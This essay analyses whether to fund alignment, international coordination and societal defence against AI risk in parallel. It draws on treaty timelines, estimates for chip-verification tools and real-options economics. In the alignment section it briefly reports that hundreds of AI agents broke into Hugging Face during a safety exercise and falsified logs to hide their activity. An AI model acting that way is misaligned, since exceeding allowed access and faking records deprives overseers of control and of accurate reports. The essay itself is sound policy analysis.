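# Option value of early investment in slow-maturing routes to AI safety

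## What is the claim that long lead times call for parallel work?

Option value is the value of being able to act later without committing now. The idea applies to budgeting for AI safety. Many researchers and officials think AI systems may, within years or decades, become capable of causing catastrophic harm by accident or through misuse. They have proposed several ways to prevent that harm. Because each may take years to develop and nobody knows how many years remain, some strategists conclude that work on every serious approach has to begin now, in parallel. Economists have studied similar decisions in other industries, notably oil, as real options.

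Most of the proposals belong to one of three broad routes. One is alignment, the technical work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Some of this work aims to hand alignment research over to AI. That was the goal of the now-disbanded Superalignment team at the AI company OpenAI, and it is now a key focus of the Alignment Science team at its rival Anthropic, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

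Coordination means laws, agreements and verification that let companies and states limit or pace AI development. An example is Plan A, a scheme from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. *Introducing Plan A* describes how two countries would trace almost all existing AI chips (the planners estimate 98.5 per cent), move them into licensed data centres and admit each other's auditors.

Defence covers measures that protect society even if dangerous AI exists. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention add broad genetic sequencing to its existing checks on travellers, wastewater and clinics. This would detect a novel pathogen early, whether a person or an AI designed it.

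The routes depend on one another. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes an agreement that ends once alignment research and society's resilience have lowered the risk enough for development to continue, so coordination serves largely to give the other two routes time. Fist and Khan's group similarly argue that a more resilient society could let AI advance further before anyone needs to slow it. A route that solves nothing on its own can therefore be worth investing in if it gives another route time to finish.

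A route's lead time *L* is the time from starting serious work on it to having something usable. The deadline *D* is the date, unknown in advance, after which a usable result would come too late to help. A route started at time *s* helps only if *s* + *L* falls before *D*, so the last useful starting date is *D* − *L*.

Planners can't count back from *D* because they have only a range of guesses about when it will fall. *Foundational beliefs* (2026), an essay on AI strategy, adopts Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030, and assumes that humanity's fate will be settled by the time superintelligence arrives, if not earlier. On that forecast, a route with a four-year lead time that starts at the end of 2026 has even odds of being ready in time, and each year of delay lowers those odds.

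Some deadlines are only months away. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese and open-weight models trailed the American frontier by about eight months. They concluded that the United States had around four months to prepare before Chinese organisations could widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose release had marked a jump in AI hacking ability. They also recommend a multi-year project to rewrite insecure code, which would miss that date but could still be ready in time for later, worse threats.

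### The argument in premises

The case for working on all three routes at once runs as follows.

1. Nobody knows which route the world will need, or which will work.
2. Each route has a lead time of years.
3. Money spent late cannot make good a late start.
4. Therefore work on all three must start now.

The claim also depends on the unstated premise that the loss from having no working route is far greater than the cost of starting three. Most people who worry about catastrophic AI risk would accept this premise.

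The first premise looks solid. *Foundational beliefs* gives a political reason for it: a treaty to pause AI might be an excellent choice in some futures, but it is not realistic if the United States and China are at war. Whether designing verification for such a treaty proves vital or irrelevant therefore depends on events that nobody can forecast. Strategists also confidently rule out different routes, which supports the premise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty proposal calls defensive technology a noble aim that appears insufficient. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, see no realistic chance of a treaty against frontier AI development in the near future, and would not want one anyway. Both could be right, in which case safety would depend almost entirely on alignment, but it seems more likely that at least one is overconfident.

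Winter and Bullock state the second premise most plainly, writing that "institutional lead times are long". Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers all take years. They are writing about governments' capacity to regulate, which is only part of coordination. Fist and Khan's group explain why lead times are long in defence against engineered pathogens. Attackers mostly lack information and hands-on know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders lack factories and physical infrastructure, where AI helps less. The premise is hardest to assess for alignment, because nobody can say what a finished solution would look like. Because of that uncertainty, the treaty proposal prepares for a long halt.

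The third premise is the most open to attack. Winter and Bullock accept it, at least for government capacity. They argue that if the work begins only once the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay from September 2026, disputes the premise for a large part of coordination. On this view, the decisive moment will resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days, more than the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which took five years to negotiate and implement. After a few weeks of improvisation, the United States and China would strike an interim deal that relied on spies, satellites and inspectors. The deal would provide about three months, during which money and talent would flood in.

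Fewer than 100 full-time people now think seriously about how to monitor and verify frontier AI, and the essay's author would not be surprised by a hundredfold to thousandfold increase. The US federal government provided about $4.6 trillion in Covid relief funding, and a tiny fraction of such a sum would far exceed everything ever spent on AI verification. Elaborate research, such as cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model, can therefore wait until more people and money arrive.

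This part of the argument is weak, because late money works in this story only after a rough agreement has pushed the deadline back, and three months is not long to turn thousands of newcomers into a functioning research programme. The essay also lists substantial work that cannot wait: inspection protocols, chip accounting along the supply chain, satellite monitoring, and a memo ready for the president. Fist and colleagues go further and want work on prototypes of verification technology to start now. They argue that without this technology, slowing AI development may in practice mean stopping it. I don't think premise three is simply true or false.

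The claim is probably false as a general rule, since a rich government in a panic can buy a great deal. It does hold for work that needs calendar time or the trust of a suspicious counterpart.

### Starting now and funding equally

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion only settles when to start each route, not how much to spend on it. Suppose a funder has 100 units to spend over the next few years. Balanced funding gives all three routes comparable, substantial shares from the start, say 33 each. Seeding funds routes at a small scale so that they can grow later, perhaps with 5 units each and 85 in reserve until better evidence arrives. Concentration gives nearly everything, about 95 units, to the route that the funder judges most promising. Mixtures are also possible, such as 80 for the favourite and 10 for each of the others.

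Balanced funding and seeding are both consistent with the argument. Concentration is consistent with it only if somebody else starts the neglected routes. To choose among these patterns, a funder needs facts that are not in the premises, such as whether a route has a minimum effective scale, a level of spending below which it makes no useful progress. For example, if the minimum for alignment is 20 units, a seed of 5 is wasted.

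Drafting an international agreement early is a good example of a low-cost investment in coordination, because writing the text costs little compared with carrying it out. Chatham House, a London policy institute, cites the Montreal Protocol amendment that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of powerful greenhouse gases. A US-led draft was complete years before countries were politically aligned at Kigali in 2016, and having it ready made global agreement faster.

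*AI governance needs a theory of victory*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, allows for concentrating on one or a few routes. A theory of victory pairs a safe end state with a strategy for reaching it, and the group's candidates include a moratorium on AI development and the deliberate acceleration of defensive technology. The group prefers steps that serve several theories at once, such as raising public awareness or strengthening governance organisations. Where few such steps exist, it suggests that actors might "go all in" on one theory or a small compatible set. Spending on shared steps belongs to no single route, which complicates the split into 100 units.

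### Paying for the right to decide later

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a larger investment later, bought with a smaller one now. The standard example is an oil lease. AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, explains that a lease lets a company survey the land, the survey gives it the chance to drill an exploratory well, and a successful well gives it the chance to develop the field. The company can walk away at each stage.

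Suppose drilling costs $10 million and the land has a one-in-five chance of holding oil worth $40 million. Drilling today has an expected value of 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −$2 million, so a company that must decide today declines. Now suppose a lease costs $1 million, and the company will learn from neighbours' wells whether the oil is there before the lease runs out. It then drills only if there is oil, and the expected value becomes 0.2 × (40 − 10) − 1 = $5 million. The gain comes entirely from learning the result before paying to drill. *What an option is worth for an exploration opportunity*, in Oil & Gas Journal, gives this motive for taking an option in a little-known area, where other operators' drilling will firm up the estimates.

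*The Economics of Time-Limited Development Options*, a study of the Louisiana shale boom, describes the usual lease clause, which requires a firm to complete a well by a set date or lose the lease. Firms there bunched their drilling just before the deadline.

In AI safety, the premium (what the holder pays for the option) is the cost of seeding a route, such as salaries for a small team, a prototype or a draft agreement. Exercising the option means making the larger follow-on investment, such as a national programme to harden software or an agreement with inspectors on site. The option expires on the last date when that larger effort could start and still finish before the deadline. If a seeded route needs two more years of full-scale work, its option expires two years before the deadline.

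The analogy is loose in places. Louisiana's oil companies could safely wait until the last months of their leases because they knew from their contracts when the leases would expire, but nobody knows the equivalent date for a route to AI safety. A lease also secures a legal right to drill, whereas a seed grant secures much less, since the team may disperse or legislators may refuse to act on the draft.

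Option reasoning can also favour delay, because there is value in putting off an irreversible commitment until more is known (the option to wait). Winter and Bullock want governments to start building the capacity to regulate at once but to hold off on heavy regulation, because rules tend to stick once made. In a shorter version of the case, Bullock (2026) concedes a libertarian worry that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. In option terms, the holder can exercise too early as well as too late, even if the premium was low.

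This reasoning has already entered policy debate. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, read the letter as a call to build an option. Its analysts found the evidence of severe risk uncertain but still backed preparation, provided that each measure costs little or brings clear benefits even if the danger never materialises. In option terms, they want a low premium, which is closer to seeding than to balanced funding.

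### Whose decision it is

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on keeping options open, and that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted would pay for itself many times over. If they are right, a government need not choose among routes for lack of money, but it can still run short of people. Fist and colleagues count barely 50 people worldwide working on verification technology, even by optimistic measures, so equal budgets for three routes could leave one of them with nobody to hire. Unlike other funders, governments can also exercise most of these options themselves, since they can pass laws, sign agreements and stockpile medicines.

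A single foundation has a small budget and can do none of those things. Its natural role is to pay premiums on options that a government or company would later exercise. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* recommends this kind of spending, through prizes for ready-to-use verification tools, and names the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic Institute as well placed to fund them. A foundation's best choice depends heavily on what others already fund. AI companies employ their own alignment teams, so a foundation might make overall spending more balanced by giving its whole budget to coordination.

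No one controls the budget for the whole field. *Foundational beliefs* recommends that the field pursue a portfolio of strategies while each person and organisation specialises. This works if the specialists spread out, but they may not. If a dozen foundations read the same essays and each decides that the same route is the most promising, the field will end up concentrated on that route without anyone having planned it.

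## How long does each route take to mature?

The argument for parallel work assumes that each route takes years. Duration alone can't show that a late start is fatal, because a bigger budget may shorten one eight-year project much more than another. It helps to split lead time into three parts.

Part of the time a route takes to mature goes to work that money can speed up, for example by hiring more people to write inspection manuals or buying more machines to make masks. Part goes to work that people must do in sequence because each step needs the result of the last, as when engineers attack a prototype, find a hole and redesign it. The rest is spent waiting for others to decide, such as a parliament that has to vote or a hospital that has to take its computers offline for an update.

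If these durations, *M*, *Q* and *W*, follow one another, the project takes *L* = *M* + *Q* + *W*, and a funder who spends *k* times as much can at best shorten it to *L* = *M*/*k* + *Q* + *W*. A project with *M* = 4 years, *Q* = 2 and *W* = 3 takes nine years. A tenfold budget cuts that to 5.4, and no budget can cut it below five. A funder can also pay for stages to overlap. If diplomats negotiate (*W*) while engineers complete *M* and *Q*, the project takes only as long as the slower group, which is six years on the ordinary budget and three on the tenfold one. The funder then risks paying for equipment that the diplomats later reject.

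### Coordination: how long treaties take

Four agreements give a sense of how long governments need to turn a proposal into binding law.

| Agreement | Start | Text agreed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 (Irish proposal at the UN) | June 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 (working group in Geneva) | September 1992 | April 1997 | 17 years |
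| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | January 1982 (UN working group) | September 1987 | January 1989 | 7 years |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2019 (feasibility committee) | May 2024 | Not by 23 October 2026 | Over 7 years so far |

The totals depend on where the count begins. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years, which fits the main negotiations from 1965 but omits the seven years between Ireland raising the idea and the start of those negotiations. The chemical convention's total would be even longer if the count began in 1972, when the states that banned biological weapons promised to negotiate a chemical ban.

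A good share of these totals was spent waiting for the treaties to enter into force. After opening for signature, the Montreal Protocol took 15 months and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years because it needed 65 ratifications.

The AI convention is the closest precedent in subject. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, spent two years drafting it with the EU and 11 outside governments, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification,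 by the EU, which doesn't count towards the three member states. If four more governments ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

Little of this delay comes from opposition. The European Parliament backed ratification by 455 votes to 101 (Newsbeast, *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*), but the EU still took 20 months to go from signature to ratification. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, lists the steps a government may have to complete: a parliamentary decision, talks between ministries, a legal review and perhaps new domestic rules. It also describes a weak incentive to finish, since governments gain a reputation for supporting AI rules when they sign, while ratification would set up a conference of the parties that monitors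 them. Extra money does little about either problem. This convention also requires far less of its members than a limit on AI development would.

Fear can speed up international cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that produced deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. The UN Security Council passed binding counter-terrorism rules 17 days after the 2001 attacks. Washington and Moscow had a working hotline about ten months after the missile crisis. In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks, and it took effect that October.

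A crisis can shorten the wait, but the 1963 test ban is a less encouraging example than it looks. The negotiators in Moscow drew on five years of earlier talks, and the three governments got their quick deal by leaving out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on inspections.

The current attempt at a US-Chinese warning system for AI accidents shows the usual pace of international agreements. The two governments discussed an emergency notification mechanism in September 2026, and it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government must make its own companies report serious incidents before the two can agree on a threshold for telling each other. Lee and Hedlin,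 in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. They expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

Average completion times for past treaties are biased in two directions. They leave out unfinished treaties such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, so they understate how long treaties take. But few of the negotiators thought they had only a few years, so the averages may overstate how long frightened governments would need.

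### Coordination: how long the checking tools take

Rival states are unlikely to limit AI unless they can check each other's compliance, so verification accounts for much of this route's lead time. Published estimates range from about one to eight years.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate how verifiable several kinds of agreement are today and would be after five years of serious effort. Rules on what data centres may compute go from unverifiable to verifiable. Detecting and responding to an emergency inside a data centre reaches only "maybe", and rules on AI-enabled weapons remain hard to check. The ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train a large model across many small, scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency.

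*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives separate estimates for different verification technologies. Scher and Thiergart expect a secure processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with an existing AI chip to monitor it, to take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time to replace enough of the old ones. Chips that can run finished models but can't practically train new ones would need at least two years, plus time for mass production, and may prove impossible. The paper gives no figure for a data centre that both sides trust, which could require years of joint work because any firm in the supply chain might have hidden a weakness in the hardware.

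*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats a longer estimate from earlier researchers that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Most of the gap between this estimate and Scher and Thiergart's figure for new chips comes from the four years allowed for replacing old chips. Ansari also rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

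Money can shorten part of this by funding several competing designs, larger factories and better laboratories. It does less to speed up the cycle of building a device, attacking it and rebuilding it, or to make data-centre owners retire working chips sooner. Retrofitting a sealed processor avoids the wait for owners to retire their chips, which is why its estimate is so much shorter.

These numbers deserve less confidence than their agreement suggests, because they are judgements from overlapping groups of experts. Onni Aarne, whose group produced the four-year deployment figure, and Aaron Scher both co-wrote Harack and colleagues' report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the RAND paper. No team has yet finished a treaty-grade system that the forecasts could be checked against.

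Progress so far favours the longer estimates. The field's founding paper appeared in 2020, and by mid-2026 the work had reached pilots on single racks of chips, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that records a data centre's network traffic. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers, still called for further research and testing before governments could settle on practical arrangements. A defender of the short estimates could fairly reply that they count from the start of serious effort, which a field of about 50 people has not yet begun.

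#### Can inspectors replace the missing technology?

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think there is mostly no need to wait for technology, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies now. Scher and Thiergart agree that access can often substitute for technology and that physical inspections could begin immediately. Baker and colleagues say much the same of whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

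The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a timetable for monitoring computing clusters. It measures their size in H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips. Authorities would be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100s by day 10 and every cluster above 100 by day 100. They would spend the next two years on those between 16 and 100.

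Governments are more reluctant to grant access than to accept technology. Chatham House argues that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training processes. Devices that confirm compliance without revealing secrets are meant to avoid that objection. The lead time for verification therefore depends on politics. It is close to zero if leaders are frightened enough to admit auditors, but otherwise coordination may have to wait for the full research programme.

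Better tools can also speed up political agreement. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of checking missiles late in the Cold War widened the options for arms control, which eventually enabled the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

### Alignment: a four-year goal and no clock

OpenAI set the clearest public timetable for alignment. In July 2023, its *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

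OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then run it at enormous scale. The company would first develop a training method that works where humans can't judge the answers, then check the resulting model for bad behaviour and troubling internal processes. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them. OpenAI would count the alignment problem as solved only if the evidence convinced the wider machine-learning and safety community.

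The announcement lists these steps but gives no schedule for them. OpenAI said in the same post that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Four years seems to be how long the company thought it might have, rather than an estimate of how long the work would take.

The timetable was never really tested. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the computing power it was promised. Baker and colleagues cite that reporting as a case of a leading company falling short of a commitment to invest in safety. The four years end in July 2027, and nobody claims to have met the goal. The episode reveals little about how long alignment takes, but it is good evidence that a company's changing priorities can stop the work at any point.

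Later statements don't give a timeline either. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued in November 2025 that the problem remained hard and unsolved, largely because researchers hadn't yet encountered its most difficult parts. Leike, by then also at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that alignment wasn't solved but increasingly looked solvable. They can read the same evidence with such different emphasis because neither has a finished example to compare it with.

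Events of 2026 support the "unsolved" half of both statements. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His remark is an opinion about an extreme case and includes no estimate of how long a solution would take.

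Older estimates are vaguer and longer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that many experts think safeguards may need many years or decades of concerted research. Scher and Thiergart give a rare conditional estimate for the narrower task of training AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help violate a treaty. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of substantial effort, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

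Alignment's lead time is hard to state because the work depends on the systems being aligned. Funders can pay for researchers and computing power, and AI systems may do part of the research. But a method that works on one generation of models needs testing on the next, and the decisive tests require systems that developers haven't built yet. Those tests have to wait for advances in capability, however much anyone spends beforehand.

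### Defence: quick fixes and slow replacement

Defence has the best records because people have already deployed these measures against ordinary hackers and natural diseases.

Software flaws can be patched quickly, but installing the patches everywhere takes much longer. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in a vast number of programs. Its maintainers released a first fix within days, but the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in July 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Log4j is an extreme case of a common pattern. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took around 55 days after a patch came out to repair half of the flaws that criminals were already exploiting, and about 8 per cent remained open after a year. The WannaCry attack, which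 disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch.

Money or a capable AI system can speed up writing the patch, but installing it depends on thousands of separate owners. Some don't know that they run the software, and others can't easily switch off a power station or a hospital scanner.

Replacing software takes far longer than patching it. The US standards agency NIST began looking for encryption that could withstand quantum computers in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024. The government aims to complete the switch by 2035, so the process would take 19 years even though almost no one opposes it. Google got results sooner with its Android operating system by writing new code in languages that prevent a common class of memory error and leaving most old code alone. The share of Android's security flaws due to such errors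 fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. A multi-year rewriting project of the kind that Fist and colleagues recommend could therefore bring benefits well before it is finished.

Vaccines are the best-known case of a shortened lead time. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, the usual benchmark for speed, had taken about four years. Much of the gain came from paying manufacturers to produce doses before anyone knew whether they worked, so that production overlapped with testing.

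Some waiting remained because enough trial volunteers had to catch the disease to show a difference, and the US regulator wanted a median of two months' observation after the last dose. The 11 months also exclude earlier work. Researchers had learned how to stabilise the key protein while studying related coronaviruses, and the messenger-RNA technique was decades old. A vaccine for a new pathogen from an unfamiliar family could take much longer. Distribution also took time after authorisation, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

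Protective equipment is available almost immediately if it is already in a warehouse, but making it during an emergency can take many months. At the start of 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, which filter out most airborne particles. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. The manufacturer 3M raised its American output roughly fourfold during 2020, but this took most of the year, even for a large company with an existing product and urgent demand.

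Detection networks are somewhere in between. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a national wastewater programme in September 2020, and it grew to more than a thousand sites within about three years. Its airport testing programme began as a pilot in autumn 2021 and caught new Omicron variants within months. Both programmes started with a virus that scientists already knew how to find. Finding an unknown one requires broad genetic sequencing and people who can quickly decide whether a strange signal matters. There is little experience from which to estimate how long a national system of that kind would take to mature.

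### Which route is slowest

The ranges below are measured from the start of serious work. The ranges for verification tools and alignment are forecasts, and the others come mainly from past cases.

| Route and measure | Range | Quality of evidence | What money cannot shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination: emergency measures | Weeks to about a year | A few crises, some with years of prior talks | Leaders' consent |
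| Coordination: binding treaty | 7 to 17 years, or never | Firm dates, very few cases | Ratification and mutual trust |
| Coordination: verification tools | 1 to 8 years | Expert judgement from overlapping authors | Repeated testing, retirement of old chips |
| Alignment | A four-year goal to "decades" | Very poor, no completed case | Tests on systems that do not exist yet |
| Defence: software patches | Weeks to a year, with a tail of a decade | Good, many observations | Owners' decisions to install |
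| Defence: replacing software | 5 to 20 years | Fair, a few large cases | Turnover of old systems |
| Defence: vaccines | 11 months to 4 years before authorisation | Good dates, unusually favourable recent case | Trial follow-up |
| Defence: masks and detection | Immediate from a stockpile, otherwise 1 to 3 years | Fair for known diseases, thin for unknown ones | Factory set-up and, for detection, response decisions |

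Of the measures with a track record, a binding treaty between rivals takes the longest, and it could take longer still if negotiators refuse to start until the missing verification tools exist. Replacing old infrastructure software takes nearly as long, so defensive measures aren't always quick. The second premise holds for treaties and software replacement, but not for stockpiled masks or for auditors whom frightened governments let in.

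We can't place alignment in this ranking because it might take longer than any treaty, or a good automated researcher might finish most of it in a few years. Many people believe it is the slowest route, and they may be right, but they are judging by how hard the problem looks.

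## When is it better to start early than to wait and learn?

A long lead time is a reason to start early only if waiting has little value. Economists have studied the option to wait since the 1970s, and their usual conclusion is a reason not to start everything now.

### What waiting is worth

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, use the example of a canal through the Everglades. Building it would permanently destroy the wetlands' ecology, while postponing it leaves the choice open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the canal is worth 30 units and that the wetlands have a one-in-four chance of being worth 100 and are otherwise worth nothing. Building today has an expected gain of 30 − 25 = 5, so a simple cost-benefit test favours it. But if scientists will settle the question next year, the government can wait and build only if the wetlands prove worthless,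 for an expected gain of 0.75 × 30 = 22.5. The extra 17.5 is the value of the option to wait.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this value, as did Claude Henry. Environmental economists call it quasi-option value. The OECD, in its treatment of cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If the government could restore the wetlands for free, or if no scientist were studying them, it would gain nothing by waiting.

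Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds on the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption is natural for wetlands but doubtful for research, where people often have to do the work to find out whether it can succeed.

McDonald and Siegel's own model covers a firm that can invest at any time. The project's value drifts up and down at random, its cost is fixed, and the firm can't get its money back. The firm should invest only when the value reaches some multiple *H* of the cost. If the value has no upward or downward trend, their formula reduces to

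*H* = *ε*/(*ε* − 1), where *ε* is the root above 1 of ½*σ*²*ε*(*ε* − 1) = *r*.

Here *r* is the yearly interest rate and *σ*² measures how much the project's value fluctuates from year to year. When *r* and *σ*² are both 0.02, *ε* and *H* equal 2, so a firm should wait to invest in a project costing 100 until it is worth 200. Fluctuations raise the hurdle *H* because a firm that hasn't yet invested can profit from good news and ignore bad news. For a very volatile project, with *σ*² at 0.3, the hurdle rises to 9.4.

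Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, made this way of thinking standard. The approach had developed separately from the environmental work, so Anthony Fisher returned to the subject in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) to consider how the two kinds of option value are related.

Unlike the firm in the basic model, a funder of AI safety can't wait forever. McDonald and Siegel also consider an opportunity that may vanish at an unknown date, and find that a constant yearly chance of losing it has the same effect as adding that chance to the interest rate. Suppose there is an 18 per cent chance each year that it becomes too late for starting a route to be useful, which gives roughly even odds of this happening within four years. Then *r* rises from 0.02 to 0.20, and the hurdle falls from 2 to 1.25 for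 the steadier project and from 9.4 to 2.3 for the volatile one.

A deadline greatly weakens the case for waiting but does not eliminate it. A funder facing a very volatile payoff and an 18 per cent yearly risk should still demand a payoff worth more than twice the cost before making an irreversible commitment. This result applies to committing the whole investment at once, but a funder can often spend a little before deciding on the rest.

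Option value can also be a reason to act early. If nobody can reverse the damage from a missed deadline, then doing nothing is an irreversible choice, and acting early may keep more options open. Under this theory, the better choice depends on whether a premature start or a late one is harder to undo.

### Projects that take years to build

In McDonald and Siegel's model, a firm receives its project as soon as it pays for it. Later economists studied projects that take years to build and reached opposite conclusions.

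In 1987, Saman Majd and Robert Pindyck modelled a firm that builds in stages, up to a maximum speed. The firm can change its plans at no cost as news arrives, but it cannot exit once the project is complete. In this model, uncertainty makes the firm even more cautious. In 1996, Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange assumed instead that the firm commits its money up front and can abandon the finished project if conditions turn out badly. In their model, more uncertainty can make the firm start sooner.

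A simplified example helps explain the later model. A mine costs 50, takes three years to build and will be worth 50 when it opens, so starting it gains nothing. If instead it will be worth either 130 or −30, with equal odds, the average is still 50, but the owner can abandon the mine rather than take the loss. The mine is then worth 0.5 × 130 = 65, and starting it gains 15. An owner who waits for a high price before starting still has to spend three years building, and the price may have fallen by then. Uncertainty has increased both the gain from having a mine ready and the cost of not having one.

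In *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build* (2018), Marmer and Slade tested the idea on copper mines in the United States. They chose mining because it fits the conditions of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. The owner either goes ahead or waits, the smelter or leaching plant takes years to build, copper prices swing widely, and the owner can postpone the opening or abandon the mine. They collected records of 441 mines, found opening dates for 353, and studied openings from 1835 to 1986. Greater uncertainty encouraged investment and, for many mines, lowered the copper price at which owners went ahead.

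That is useful evidence that the reversal happens in practice, though Marmer and Slade had to use imperfect proxies for some key quantities because their records span 150 years. Most of the other studies they review find the standard effect. Uncertainty significantly delayed oil-well drilling in one and refinery expansions in another. Wells are quick to drill, so their owners lose little by waiting for news.

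The length of the lag therefore matters. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, calculated the best plan for a firm resembling an electricity company that must meet uncertain demand. When a plant takes one year to build, uncertainty delays investment. When it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect, and for plausible numbers it leads the firm to invest slightly earlier in a smaller plant. They also prove that if the lag is long enough and the firm doesn't discount the future, the best plan is the same as if the firm knew demand in advance.

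They also found that the best time to start a new plant depends on the total capacity already installed or under construction, because the plants under construction will be finished by the time the new one opens. By the same logic, a safety funder deciding when to start a project should count the projects other funders have started as well as those they have completed.

More uncertainty does not always favor starting earlier. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) exactly solves a reworked version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. When the lag between investment and payoff is short, more uncertainty always discourages investment. When the lag is long, investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls, and a longer lag widens the range over which it rises. The payoffs of AI safety work are uncertain enough that they could easily fall in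 the range where more uncertainty reduces investment.

The three routes differ in how well they meet the condition about abandonment. A government can leave a finished verification device in a warehouse if no treaty comes, and a stockpile of masks does little harm if no pandemic arrives. A regulator with a staff, a budget and legal powers is harder to close. Bar-Ilan and Strange's result therefore supports an early start on equipment and research more strongly than on permanent institutions.

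### Evidence that only the work can produce

Waiting has no informational value if nothing will be learned in the meantime. In 1981 Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman analysed projects in which a sponsor pays stage by stage, learns more at each stage and receives the benefit only at the end. They showed that it can be right to fund the first stages even if committing to the whole project would lose money on average, because early spending produces information as well as progress.

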